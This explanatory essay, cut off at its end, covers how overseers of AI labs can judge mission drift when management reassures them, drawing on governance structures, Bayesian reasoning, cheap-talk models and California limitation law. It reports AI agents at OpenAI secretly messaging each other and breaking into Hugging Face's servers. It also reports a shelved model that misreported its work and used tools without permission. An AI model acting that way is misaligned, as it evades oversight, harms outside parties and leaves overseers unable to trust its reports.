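# How overseers of AI labs can detect mission drift when management keeps reassuring them

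## Mission drift at AI labs and the people who watch for it

Several companies that build the most advanced AI systems have promised to serve the public as well as their investors. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares the mission statements of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all three of which claim to work for the benefit of humanity. Mission drift is an organisation's gradual move away from the purpose its founders or funders gave it, without an open decision to change that purpose. An overseer is anyone outside daily management with a duty or right to hold a lab to its mission, such as a nonprofit director, trustee, donor, attorney general or regulator. Overseers learn most of what they know about a lab from its managers.

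An exchange from September 2017 is typical of what happens when an overseer starts to worry. OpenAI was then a nonprofit research lab less than two years old. Elon Musk co-chaired it with Sam Altman and was one of its largest donors. The other founders seemed to favour adding a for-profit affiliate. On 20 September Musk told them to do something on their own or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and said he would stop funding the lab until they made a firm commitment. Altman answered the next day, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted both messages in her 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, in the lawsuit Musk later brought.

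Altman's answer was a reassurance, meaning a statement by management that the mission is intact, without documents or access that would let the listener check it. He may have described his attitude truthfully, but Musk could not have worked out from the answer that OpenAI would announce a for-profit subsidiary eighteen months later.

### Drift, open change and new means

Mission drift is harder for overseers to spot than an open change of purpose, because there is no board vote or amended founding document to show what changed and when. An article on nonprofit governance in the Stanford Social Innovation Review helps to explain why. It argues that nearly every decision deviates a little from the mission, which it calls "True North". This includes "nondecisions", where the organisation carries on along the easiest path and ends up off course. In one case it describes, the executive director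 of a performing arts centre launched several highly visible projects that together looked like a new strategy, but never discussed the new direction with the board. The director treated each project as a vote of confidence, while the board quarrelled over the projects one at a time and never addressed the overall direction.

Drift is harder to distinguish from a new means to the same purpose, because one event can fit both descriptions. When OpenAI announced its for-profit subsidiary in March 2019, it said the subsidiary would raise capital "while still serving" the mission. By that account, only the fundraising had changed. Musk's lawyers argued at the 2026 trial that the subsidiary had come to control the nonprofit, according to the NPR story *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (Michigan Public). Nobody could tell from the 2019 announcement which side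 was right, because that depended on what came later, above all on whether OpenAI began making decisions based on investors' interests that it used to make based on the mission.

A new way of pursuing a mission can also fail even though nobody has drifted from the mission. The same article describes a museum that raised a large sum for a parking garage because visitors complained about parking. Attendance did not rise, and the museum had to wait five years before its next big campaign for exhibits. Nobody there had given up on the mission, but the garage had displaced things that would have served it better. To classify a change, an overseer therefore has to look beyond the mission statement to budgets and staffing to find out what the change displaced.

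Drift is not always bad, and complaints about it are partly about who decided on the change. In the 1980s and 1990s, funders offered arts organisations large grants to provide arts education, which most of them had never seen as their job. The organisations took the money, and many people now consider the result a success. But the money spent on teaching did not go to actors or new symphonies, and the grants led to that trade-off before anyone had openly decided to make it.

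Mission drift is harder to detect when the mission is broad. A goal like "benefit humanity" rules out very little, so a manager can sincerely describe almost any commercial decision as serving it.

### OpenAI's overseers

OpenAI consists of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and a public benefit corporation that builds and sells the models. The directors of a public benefit corporation must balance investors' financial interests against a stated public benefit. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI describes how the Foundation controls the company. A special class of shares gives the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and the board can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to amend its mission or sell material assets. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider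 only the mission. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit it.

These powers are strong on paper, but it is doubtful whether anyone independent will use them, because the two boards have nearly the same members. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), written by critics, lists 11 members on the Foundation's board, of whom only two are not also on the company's board: Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. When the restructuring went through, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

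Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial counts against the strongest version of that charge. He recalled two formal requests to delay a model, and further delays caused by the committee's requests for more data. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, found this encouraging but noted that the public does not know when or why the committee intervened. The group also found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are all part-time, has any staff of its own.

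### Anthropic's overseers

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but no charity controls it. Its main outside check is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. In October 2026 Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out who will hold which votes. The Trust owns a single special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders will receive another single share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, including the election of the remaining directors.

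Ordinary shareholders will divide the other 49.9%, and strategic partners such as Amazon and Google hold shares that normally carry no vote (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The founders' share ends once fewer than three of them have remained at the company for 90 days, while the Trust's share has no end date.

The Trust can elect most of Anthropic's board, a power few outside bodies have over a company, but its majority has been fragile. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Trust-appointed directors now made up most of the board. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, a vacancy had reduced that majority to a three-to-three split by 7 October, and the chief executive breaks ties. The trust agreement was not public at that date, so outsiders could only guess how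 shareholders might dissolve the Trust. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from a close reading of the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

The Trust's control has an odd side effect as well. It makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under the rules of the Nasdaq stock exchange, which frees it from the usual requirement of an independent nominating and governance committee. Anthropic is using that freedom to seat its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee, Reuters reported in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

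### Overseers outside the companies

State attorneys general supervise charities. Peppiatt's *Searching for Optimal Governance on the Nonprofit Board* explains that in most cases nobody else can sue a nonprofit's directors for breach of duty, and that attorneys general rarely sue over poor oversight because they have more pressing work and such cases are hard to win. They have given OpenAI far more attention than they give most charities. California's attorney general investigated its plans for a year and a half, according to the office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, secured advance notice of significant governance changes, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). This authority comes from charity law, so it does not apply to Anthropic in the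 same way.

Donors are in a weaker position, though in California their position is stronger than Peppiatt's general rule suggests. Gonzalez Rogers held that a donor who gives for a specific charitable purpose can sue to enforce that purpose, alongside the attorney general. A gift for a charity's general purposes does not create that right.

Investors with a large enough stake in a public benefit corporation can sue over its public purpose. But they are poorly suited to protecting a mission, since drift towards profit will often benefit them. Anthropic also warns buyers of its ordinary shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

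A lab's mission concerns regulators only where a rule covers it. California's SB 53 exposes a developer to penalties for breaking its own published safety framework. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developers of general-purpose models and restrict a model's access to the market. Not For Private Gain points to a gap in these rules. In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework to comply with the two laws, and it is narrower than the company's older Preparedness Framework. It omits the older document's commitment to stop further development once a model reaches certain critical capabilities. A lab could therefore obey every rule while retreating from a promise. The US Securities and Exchange Commission requires companies that sell shares to the public to disclose a great deal, but it does not vouch for the accuracy of what they file.

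| Overseer | Source of authority | Strongest power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Foundation board | Special shares in the company; duties under Delaware law | Appoint and remove the company's directors; halt a release through its safety committee |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | A single special share in Anthropic | Elect and remove a majority of the board |
| California and Delaware attorneys general | Charity law; OpenAI's commitments of October 2025 | Take a charity or its directors to court |
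| Donors | Trust law, where the gift had a specific purpose | Sue to enforce that purpose |
| Investors | Shares and contracts; Delaware company law | Sue over the public purpose, with a large enough stake |
| EU and US regulators | The AI Act, SB 53, securities law | Fine a developer; in the EU, restrict a model's market access |

### Why overseers know less than managers

Almost all of these powers depend on someone noticing that something is wrong. Every board faces some information asymmetry, a gap between what managers know about the organisation and what its overseers know. The Stanford Social Innovation Review article describes a traditional picture of governance in which board members guard the organisation's resources with limited information, while executives have inside knowledge and control what reaches the board. Peppiatt quotes a list of reasons boards fail to challenge executives: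 they lack time, information and familiarity with the business, and they want to avoid conflict.

The gap is unusually wide at AI labs, as an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 suggests. The group Not For Private Gain pieced together the chronology. From 12 May, AI agents that should have been working in isolation were exchanging messages on an improvised message board. A team at OpenAI noticed that month but did not grasp what it meant. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to a particular test and advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents then broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. It disclosed the attack on 21 July. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the Foundation's safety committee had heard about the earlier failures.

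Part of the difficulty was technical. Specialists with direct access misread the signs, and a part-time director would have had to know which signs to ask about. The whole episode could also have fallen between two regular meetings with the attorney general's office. Only ten weeks separated the first messages from the public disclosure, and the California memorandum provides for senior managers to meet that office once a quarter, or more often as needed. Managers may not have known about the problem either, so an executive who told the board in June that the company had its agents under control might well have believed it.

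Secrecy widens the gap further. Labs have legitimate reasons for it, since describing a security hole helps attackers and revealing a training method's details helps competitors. But the same caution applies to overseers. The memorandum entitles the Foundation to reasonable access to the company's advanced research, but the terms must preserve the value of the intellectual property.

Executives also control what information reaches an overseer. Even after its long investigation, California recorded in the memorandum that the attorney general was "solely relying upon" information and representations from OpenAI. Lawyers write clauses like this to keep the right to act if the information turns out to be false, but the attorney general still depended on OpenAI for that information. A trustee or donor without an attorney general's investigative powers will depend on management even more.

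### Why the date of knowledge matters

An overseer who waits for certainty may lose the right to sue. California's statute of limitations gives a person three years to sue for fraud, starting when they discovered the facts or should have. Musk sued in August 2024. In May 2026 a jury found that he had waited too long, and the judge dismissed his claims, the German broadcaster DW reported.

So an overseer can lose a legal claim if a reassurance keeps them quiet for long enough. But suing at the first doubt would also be a mistake, since many doubts turn out to have an innocent explanation. The questions, then, are when an overseer should be treated as knowing that a lab has drifted, and what overseers should rely on instead of reassurance. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the world should judge AI developers "by externally verifiable behavior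 and results". That is a sensible standard, but it requires someone with the access to verify them.

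## How much a reassurance should change an overseer's mind

A reassurance is evidence about a lab only to the extent that a drifting lab would be less likely to give it. Managers who have kept to the mission will say so, but so will most managers who have drifted, either to avoid interference or because they sincerely believe it. Altman's 2017 answer to Musk could have come from either kind of manager.

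### Working it out with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, gives the size of the change:

P(drift | statement) = P(statement | drift) × P(drift) ÷ P(statement)

The left-hand side is the probability that the lab has drifted, given that management made the statement. On the right, P(drift) is the overseer's estimate beforehand, P(statement | drift) is how often managers of a drifting lab make the statement, and P(statement) is how often managers make it overall.

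Suppose an overseer puts the chance that a lab has drifted at 20%, and that managers offer reassurance 99% of the time when there has been no drift and 90% of the time when there has. Out of 1,000 such labs, 200 have drifted, and managers at 180 of those offer reassurance. Managers at 792 of the other 800 labs also offer it. Labs that have drifted therefore account for 180 of the 972 reassurances, so hearing one should lower the overseer's estimate from 20% to about 18.5%.

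Suppose the overseer reviews internal documents instead, and finds no sign of drift 95% of the time when the lab hasn't drifted and 30% of the time when it has.

| What the overseer learns | How often without drift | How often with drift | Chance of drift afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Management gives a reassurance | 99% | 90% | 18.5% |
| Management declines to give one | 1% | 10% | 71% |
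| The document review is clean | 95% | 30% | 7.3% |
| The document review finds problems | 5% | 70% | 78% |

These percentages are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often the managers of drifting labs offer reassurance. How far an overseer's estimate should move depends on the ratio between the two middle columns. For a reassurance that ratio is 90 to 99, which is so close to even that the estimate should barely change, whatever it was at the start. An overseer who began with a 50% estimate that the lab was drifting would end at 47.6%.

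A document review deserves more weight than management's word only if it would often catch a drifting lab. If management chose the documents, and a drifting lab would therefore still pass 90% of the time, a clean result would lower the chance of drift only to 19%, a slightly smaller drop than management's word alone would justify.

As the second row shows, drifting managers keep reassuring people because declining to would be alarming. Overseers can therefore watch for changes, such as a familiar assurance that is missing one quarter or has a new qualification.

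Repetition adds almost nothing when the reassurances come from one source, because whatever led a drifting manager to give the first one, whether self-interest or sincere error, will usually lead them to repeat it. If everyone who reassures once does so every time, the overseer's estimate of the chance of drift falls from 20% to 18.5% after the first reassurance and stays there. Ten independent reassurances would lower it to 8.8%, which is still a smaller drop than a single clean review produces. Several executives who have agreed on an answer beforehand also count as one source.

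### Why reassurances are vague

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that the speaker can make without expense or penalty and that the listener cannot check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model. A sender knows some fact and sends a message about it to a receiver, who makes a decision that affects them both. If the two want somewhat different decisions, the sender divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the truth. The closer their interests, the more the receiver can learn.

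*Lecture 4*, from an MIT course (Wolitzky, 2024), gives a version with simple numbers. Applied to a lab, the model puts the lab's faithfulness to its mission on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The overseer wants to give the manager exactly as much freedom as the lab's faithfulness deserves, while the manager always wants a bit more. If the manager wants 0.1 more, only two messages can be credible. The manager admits to trouble when faithfulness is below 0.3 and says the lab is on track when it is above 0.3.

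An overseer who hears "on track" knows only that the truth lies between 0.3 and 1, so they act on the midpoint, 0.65. An overseer who hears of trouble acts on 0.15. A manager who knows the truth is exactly 0.3 would like the overseer to act on 0.4, which is equally far from both, so they gain nothing by switching messages. A finer set of messages would not work, because managers would shade their answers upwards. Once the manager wants 0.25 more than the overseer would grant, even two messages fail, and the manager's words carry no information. Wolitzky notes that the same happens when the sender wants one particular response whatever the truth is. A manager who always wants to be left alone is such a sender.

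*Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (2009) describes laboratory experiments in which subjects played Sobel and Crawford's game. As the model predicts, less information got through when sender and receiver wanted different things. But senders consistently revealed more than the model predicts for people who care only about their own payoff. This is a reason to give a manager's words some weight, though senders in a laboratory have much less at stake than the head of an AI company.

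Overseers can also learn more from cheap talk by asking for comparisons. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller always wants a sale, so the buyer learns nothing from praise for either good alone. But the seller has no reason to lie about which of the two is better, and saying so raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. An overseer could likewise ask which commitment the lab is finding hardest to keep, rather than whether it is keeping its commitments. This works less well if management cares which answer it gives. An executive might name a problem that is easy to fix to draw attention away from a harder one.

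### When silence is informative

An overseer can learn more from a manager's silence than from a reassurance if the question has a checkable answer. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains this with a seller of boxed apples. A box can hold up to 100. The seller may be vague or say nothing but may not lie, because the buyer can count the apples later. If the seller says there are at least six, the buyer should conclude there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should assume the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the number.

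*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves a similar result for a salesman who can hold back data about a product but cannot misreport it. If the buyer assumes the worst about anything missing, the salesman does best to disclose everything relevant to the purchase.

Overseers can ask for facts that somebody could later check. A statement that OpenAI's safety committee "plays an active role" could describe almost anything, whereas Kolter's testimony that the committee had made two formal requests to delay a model could be checked against records. If an overseer asks how many such requests the committee has made and management answers with a general statement about the committee's importance, the overseer has some reason to suspect that the number is low.

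The argument depends on conditions that often don't hold at an AI lab. One is that the claim can be checked. Grossman excludes statements like "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" because nobody can settle what "best" means. A claim that a lab still benefits humanity has the same problem.

The listener also has to know that something is missing. In Milgrom's model, the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know," but a lab's director usually cannot. In the summer of 2026, a director who had never heard of the message board that OpenAI's agents were using could not have noticed that a briefing left it out. Even when directors notice a gap, the reason for it may be innocent, such as legitimate secrecy.

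Limited attention causes a different problem. In another version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a few of the many facts the salesman knows, so the salesman reports the most favourable ones, all of them true. A board may be in the same position if it reads ten charts a quarter that management chose from a hundred. The remedy is for the board to choose some of the charts itself.

Finally, an overseer has to be able to act on scepticism. Grossman's buyer can respond to silence by offering a lower price, but an overseer may have no response that mild. A director who assumed the worst about every omission would soon be trying to remove the chief executive, and if management knows the director will not go that far, it has little reason to disclose what it left out.

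### Why managers tell a demanding board less

Pressing harder can also backfire. Adams and Ferreira (2005), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, model a board that both advises the chief executive and monitors them. A chief executive who shares information gets better advice. But the information also helps the board to overrule the chief executive, who values being in control. In their model the chief executive shares information only if

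A ≥ I × V × (b − V)

Here A is how much the board's advice reduces the chief executive's uncertainty, and V is the uncertainty that remains. The value the chief executive places on control is b, and I is the board's independence from management, from 0 to 1. I × V is the extra chance that an informed board will take the decision away from the chief executive, and b − V is what the chief executive loses if that happens. A chief executive who values control highly will tell the board nothing if its independence is above a certain level.

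An AI lab's overseers differ in how much useful advice they can give. Christiano is a safety researcher and may know things that OpenAI's managers want to know, which gives them a reason to talk to him. A donor or an attorney general can rarely offer technical advice, so for them A is close to zero, and the model predicts that a chief executive who values control will volunteer nothing.

Grossman and Milgrom's results seem to support suspicion of management, while Adams and Ferreira's seem to support friendliness. They differ because of what the overseer can do when management withholds information. Adams and Ferreira assume that the board cannot profitably punish the chief executive for withholding it, because directors have limited time and may not know what they need. If a rule requires management to hand over particular documents, the chief executive can no longer choose to withhold them,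 and an independent board loses much less by being independent. Adams and Ferreira similarly conclude that, without better access to information, "simply increasing board independence is not sufficient to improve governance".

Another option is to have separate boards for advising and monitoring, as companies in Germany and some other European countries do. In the model, the chief executive then speaks freely to the advisory board, while the monitoring board can be fully independent. This works only if the advisers do not pass on what they hear, so the monitors have to find much of their information elsewhere. OpenAI gets little of this benefit because its two boards overlap heavily.

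All this is theory, and Adams and Ferreira concede that it would be hard to test how much managers share with their boards. The evidence is better on how directors feel about the information they get.

### What boards see

In autumn 2014 the Stanford Graduate School of Business, with the nonprofits BoardSource and GuideStar, surveyed 924 directors of nonprofits. Of these, 92% said their board reviewed data to evaluate the organisation's performance. But 46% had little or no confidence that the data fully and accurately measured the organisation's success in achieving its mission, and 32% were dissatisfied with the board's ability to evaluate performance. While 80% said their board formally evaluated the executive director, 39% said it set no explicit performance targets for the director.

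Nevertheless, 87% of the directors were satisfied with the executive director's performance, and 92% thought the executive director understood the mission very or extremely well. If both sets of figures cover all the respondents, at least a third of the directors were satisfied with their executive director while doubting the data they would need to judge whether the mission was succeeding. They must have been relying on something else, most likely personal impressions or the executive director's own account.

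The survey measured directors' opinions, so it does not show whether the data were poor or whether any of these organisations had drifted. Many of the nonprofits were also much smaller than an AI lab, and some boards kept track of finances by reading monthly bank statements. OpenAI's Foundation can afford far better information, but it has to measure progress towards benefiting humanity, which is harder than counting meals served.

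Donors have even less information, and their behaviour is a poor warning sign of mission drift. *Business Executives on Nonprofit Boards* (Wang and Elfenbein, 2026) used American tax filings from 2010 to 2021 to study 5,442 nonprofits that appointed a business executive to a board that had none. It compared each with similar nonprofits that appointed only other kinds of directors. After the appointment, contributions rose by about 12% relative to the comparison group, and the wording of mission statements changed modestly. The study found no evidence that the changes in mission reduced fundraising.

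Donors may not have noticed the new wording, they may have approved of it, or it may have had no effect on what the organisations did. The filings record totals for each organisation rather than the choices of individual donors, so they do not show which explanation is right. But an overseer should not infer from steady donations that a mission is intact.

### The OpenAI board in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but he got the job back a few days later. Two of the directors involved, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats when he returned. Both testified about the decision at the 2026 trial, according to *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (Associated Press, via OPB, 2026).

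Toner said in video testimony that the decision had no single cause. She described a pattern in Altman's behaviour related to "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that, by her account, the decision began when Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and scientist, confided his own concerns. Sutskever confirmed in court that he had written a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against each other.

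Altman rejected this description, telling the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, Musk's lawyers challenged him with testimony from Toner, Sutskever and former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, and with OpenAI's dealings with companies in which he had a financial stake. The jury never had to decide whom to believe, because it found that Musk had sued too late.

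The accusations deserve more weight than a reassurance because they were risky to make. Sutskever risked his position by accusing his chief executive in writing, and a person in his place would be unlikely to do that without a real grievance. But his account and Toner's are not independent evidence, since her decision drew partly on his concerns. He later signed a letter supporting Altman's return. He said he did so to keep the company from being destroyed, which leaves open whether the memo was accurate. Even if it was, a chief executive could mislead a board about many things without the lab having drifted from its mission.

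Altman's reply is hard to weigh for the reason Grossman gave. He was under oath, but no document can confirm a judgement like "trustworthy". A statement that he had told the board about a particular transaction before a particular date would have been much more useful.

A colleague of Altman, the chief executive, warned the board about him. The board then took the drastic step of firing him over a general pattern that it had trouble proving to anyone else, and he was reinstated within days. With more documents, the board might have made a more persuasive case or realized that firing him was a mistake.

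### What trust and costly acts can add

Constant suspicion still isn't a good policy. In the example above, 180 of the 1,000 labs fail the document review, and 40 of those have done nothing wrong. An overseer who treated all 180 as guilty would wrong the managers of those 40 labs, who would probably become more guarded, for the reason described in Adams and Ferreira's model. Trust also saves time, which matters because a part-time director can't check everything.

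Overseers can most safely trust a manager whose past statements have proved accurate. Grossman assumed a seller who would never deal with the buyer again, because such a seller has the most to gain from misleading people. Overseers and managers, however, deal with each other for years. If an executive's last twenty checkable statements turned out to be true, an overseer can reasonably give more weight to the next one, at least on similar subjects. This works only if somebody writes the statements down and later checks them.

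Legal consequences also make a reassurance more credible. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* notes that most theories assume either that people can withhold information but not lie, or that they can lie without consequence. Managers at a lab are usually somewhere in between. They can face expensive legal consequences for a false statement in a share prospectus, or to an attorney general who has said in writing that they are relying on it, but none for a false remark over dinner.

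Management's actions can also make a reassurance more credible, if a lab that had drifted would be less willing to take them. A warranty is a classic example, because promising free repairs is more expensive for the maker of a shoddy product than for the maker of a reliable one. Even an expensive action proves little if a drifting lab would have been just as willing to take it.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 makes a good test. The model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without human help, and the company had planned to release it in October. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had regressed in two areas: it was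 not always honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Zeff, in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026), called it a rare case of a major developer dropping a release for safety reasons.

The decision is better evidence that OpenAI takes safety seriously than a statement saying so. The company gave up a product it had already built, in a market where it was releasing new models very quickly. Anyone could also see whether the model came out in October.

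But OpenAI may have given up less than it seems by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before. Its customers therefore already had something new, and it expected its next models to be even more capable. The cancellation also helped its reputation, since Altman had joined other industry leaders that month in calling for slower development (The Irish Times, *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

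More importantly, a company that cared only about profit might have done the same. Businesses do not want to pay for an agent that misreports its work and uses tools without permission, and its maker could be sued. Suppose a lab faithful to its mission would shelve such a model 80% of the time. If a drifting lab would do so 50% of the time, the decision lowers a 20% chance of drift to 13.5%. If commercial caution raises that 50% to 75%, the chance of drift falls only to 19%. These figures, like the earlier ones, are illustrative, and an outsider has no good way to choose between them. OpenAI's internal records of the decision would help, especially if they showed how much weight managers gave to lost sales and legal risk.

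The shelving also tells overseers about only one part of OpenAI's mission. It is some evidence that the company will delay a product that fails its safety tests, but very little evidence about whether the nonprofit really controls the company or who will receive the profits. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI held back a model that worked well and that customers wanted, because it could endanger people who were not customers.

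## When the law treats someone as knowing of a wrong

A court deciding whether a lawsuit came too late has to settle on a date, though an overseer's doubts about a lab can rise and fall for years. In most cases, judges look for the day when a reasonable person in the claimant's position would have suspected wrongdoing. The time limit usually runs from that day, even if management's reassurances persuaded the claimant to wait.

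Time limits on lawsuits encourage people to bring claims promptly, let defendants collect evidence while it is fresh, and eventually free defendants from the threat of old disputes, as the Supreme Court of California explained in *Aryeh v. Canon Business Solutions* (2013). But courts also prefer to decide cases on their merits, and a rigid limit would reward people who hid their wrongdoing until time ran out. Judges and legislators have therefore made exceptions for claimants who could not fairly have been expected to sue sooner.

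California allows three years to sue for fraud, but the limit can differ for other claims. Fiduciaries are legally bound to put another's interest, or a stated purpose, before their own. The limit for suing over a breach of that duty is four years, or three if the complaint is essentially about fraud, according to the California Court of Appeal in *Dilonell v. Bua* (2020). Gonzalez Rogers's order in *Musk v. Altman* (2026) applied a two-year limit to Musk's unjust enrichment claim, which rested on an implied agreement. An overseer who claims that directors neglected the mission may therefore have a year longer to sue than one who claims that they lied about it.

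### Accrual

A claim accrues, or comes into being, when its last element is in place, and its time limit starts then. The usual elements are a wrongful act, harm, and a causal link between the two. The California Court of Appeal's *Choi v. Sagemark Consulting* (2017), a dispute over investment advice, adds that the harm must be real, though its amount need not be calculable. A threat of future harm isn't enough.

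At a lab, a leaked proposal to move a charity's technology into a company would probably count only as a threatened wrong. Once the transfer had happened, an overseer could not safely delay acting until they knew how much it had harmed the charity.

### The discovery rule and inquiry notice

Applied strictly, that rule would end many claims before anybody knew about them. The discovery rule therefore delays accrual until the claimant discovers the wrong or has reason to discover it. In *Norgart v. Upjohn*, a 1999 case about a sleeping drug, the Supreme Court of California said that a claimant reaches this point when she "at least suspects, or has reason to suspect" facts that would support a claim. She is then on inquiry notice and has to investigate; she "cannot wait for the facts to find her", as the same court put it in an earlier case quoted in *Choi*.

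A court then treats the claimant as knowing whatever a reasonable investigation would have found, even if nobody carried one out, which is called deemed knowledge. The claimant does not need to know which legal rule the defendant broke, or even who the defendant is.

Suspecting one wrong does not always start the time limit for suing over another. In 1999 Brandi Fox suffered severe complications after stomach surgery, and the next year she sued the surgeon and the hospital. In August 2001 the surgeon testified that the type of stapler he had used had caused leaks before. Fox then added the manufacturer, Ethicon, to her lawsuit. Ethicon argued that her one-year time limit for suing any possible defendant had started when she first suspected the surgeon. The Supreme Court of California rejected that argument in *Fox v. Ethicon Endo-Surgery* (2005). It held that the time limit for a particular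 claim does not start until a reasonable investigation would have revealed the facts behind that claim.

An overseer who suspects that a lab has broken a promise to publish its research isn't automatically on notice that its executives are steering contracts to companies they own. But the overseer would have to show that investigating the first problem would not have exposed the second.

Claimants also have to prove when and how they discovered the wrong, and why they could not have discovered it earlier, so poor records can lose a case. In February 2011 a director of a Californian surgical-products company told its chief executive that he might share the proceeds of his stock options with his investment partners. When the chief executive objected, the director said he had been misunderstood and had decided nothing. A California appeal court thought that this exchange alone would not necessarily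 have started the time limit for suing. But that December the company's lawyer wrote to the director as though the sharing arrangement were an established fact. The company first sought to allege fraud in June 2014, so a discovery after June 2011 would have been in time, but it lost because it could not say when it had learned the truth.

Reassurance from the claimant's own side doesn't help either. In *Gutierrez v. Mofid*, a 1985 malpractice case, a patient who suspected malpractice consulted a lawyer, who told her she had no legal remedy. Justice Grodin held that this advice did not delay the start of her time limit for suing.

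### When the defendant hides the claim

In September 1930 John Pashley was riding a streetcar when splinters of glass pierced his right eye. The railway company sent him to its own eye specialists, who told him not to see any other doctor and to come back in two years. When he did, they said his eye was in perfect condition. By his account, they knew all along that the injury would cause a cataract and destroy his sight. His vision blurred in 1942, and the following February an independent doctor told him he was permanently blind in that eye. He sued in June 1943, when the time limit for such suits was one year.

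The trial court dismissed the case, but the state's Supreme Court revived it. In *Pashley v. Pacific Electric Railway Co*, Justice Shenk (1944) wrote that the company had "lulled" Pashley into a sense of security, which excused his failure to ask anyone else. No trial had taken place, so Shenk assumed Pashley's account was true. He applied the rule of fraudulent concealment, under which defendants who hide a wrong from the person they harmed cannot use the resulting delay as a defense.

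Pashley had known about the accident from the first day and knew who was responsible. The doctors had hidden only how serious the injury was. Ordinarily, a person who knows of an injury cannot put off suing until he learns its full extent, but Shenk held that deliberate deception changes this. An overseer who noticed a small change at a lab could make a similar argument if executives had hidden how large the change was.

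Because the company had volunteered to treat Pashley, it had a duty to tell him the whole truth. Shenk quoted a general rule about anyone who chooses to answer a question: "If he speaks at all he must make a full and fair disclosure." He also held the company responsible for its doctors' deception because the company stood to gain from it. A lab executive who misled a donor by telling only part of the truth could therefore be acting for the lab in concealing a claim.

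However, a reassurance counts as fraudulent concealment only if the speaker knew it was false. Shenk distinguished an Iowa case in which a doctor called an X-ray burn temporary and the judges treated the statement as an opinion. A sincere but mistaken reassurance would not qualify, though it might still help explain why a reasonable overseer saw nothing to investigate.

Equitable estoppel can apply even to claimants who know they have a claim. If the defendant persuades them not to sue, and they reasonably wait until the time limit has passed, a court can forbid the defendant to rely on that limit. Shenk's opinion draws on both ideas, but the difference matters to an overseer who is already suspicious. Management can't conceal what the overseer has already found out by saying "Nothing is wrong." But a promise such as "Give us until June and we will reverse it" might support an estoppel if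 the overseer held off suing because of it.

### A late start and a pause

Lawyers often call all of these rules "tolling", but delaying the start of a time limit and pausing it lead to different deadlines. Suppose the limit is three years and the wrong happened on 1 January 2021. If the claimant had no reason to suspect it until 1 July 2023, delayed accrual gives them three full years from then, until 1 July 2026. If they instead knew at once, and after a year something paused the limit for eighteen months, it would restart on 1 July 2023 with two years left and run out on 1 July 2025.

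Courts have described fraudulent concealment in both ways. Equitable tolling in California is a clearer example of a true pause. It can pause the time limit while a claimant pursues another remedy in good faith, such as a formal complaints procedure, as long as the defendant has had fair notice of the claim. Private talks with a chief executive would probably not qualify. A tolling agreement is safer. This is a contract in which a possible defendant agrees to pause the time limit while the parties investigate or negotiate.

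### What a fiduciary relationship changes

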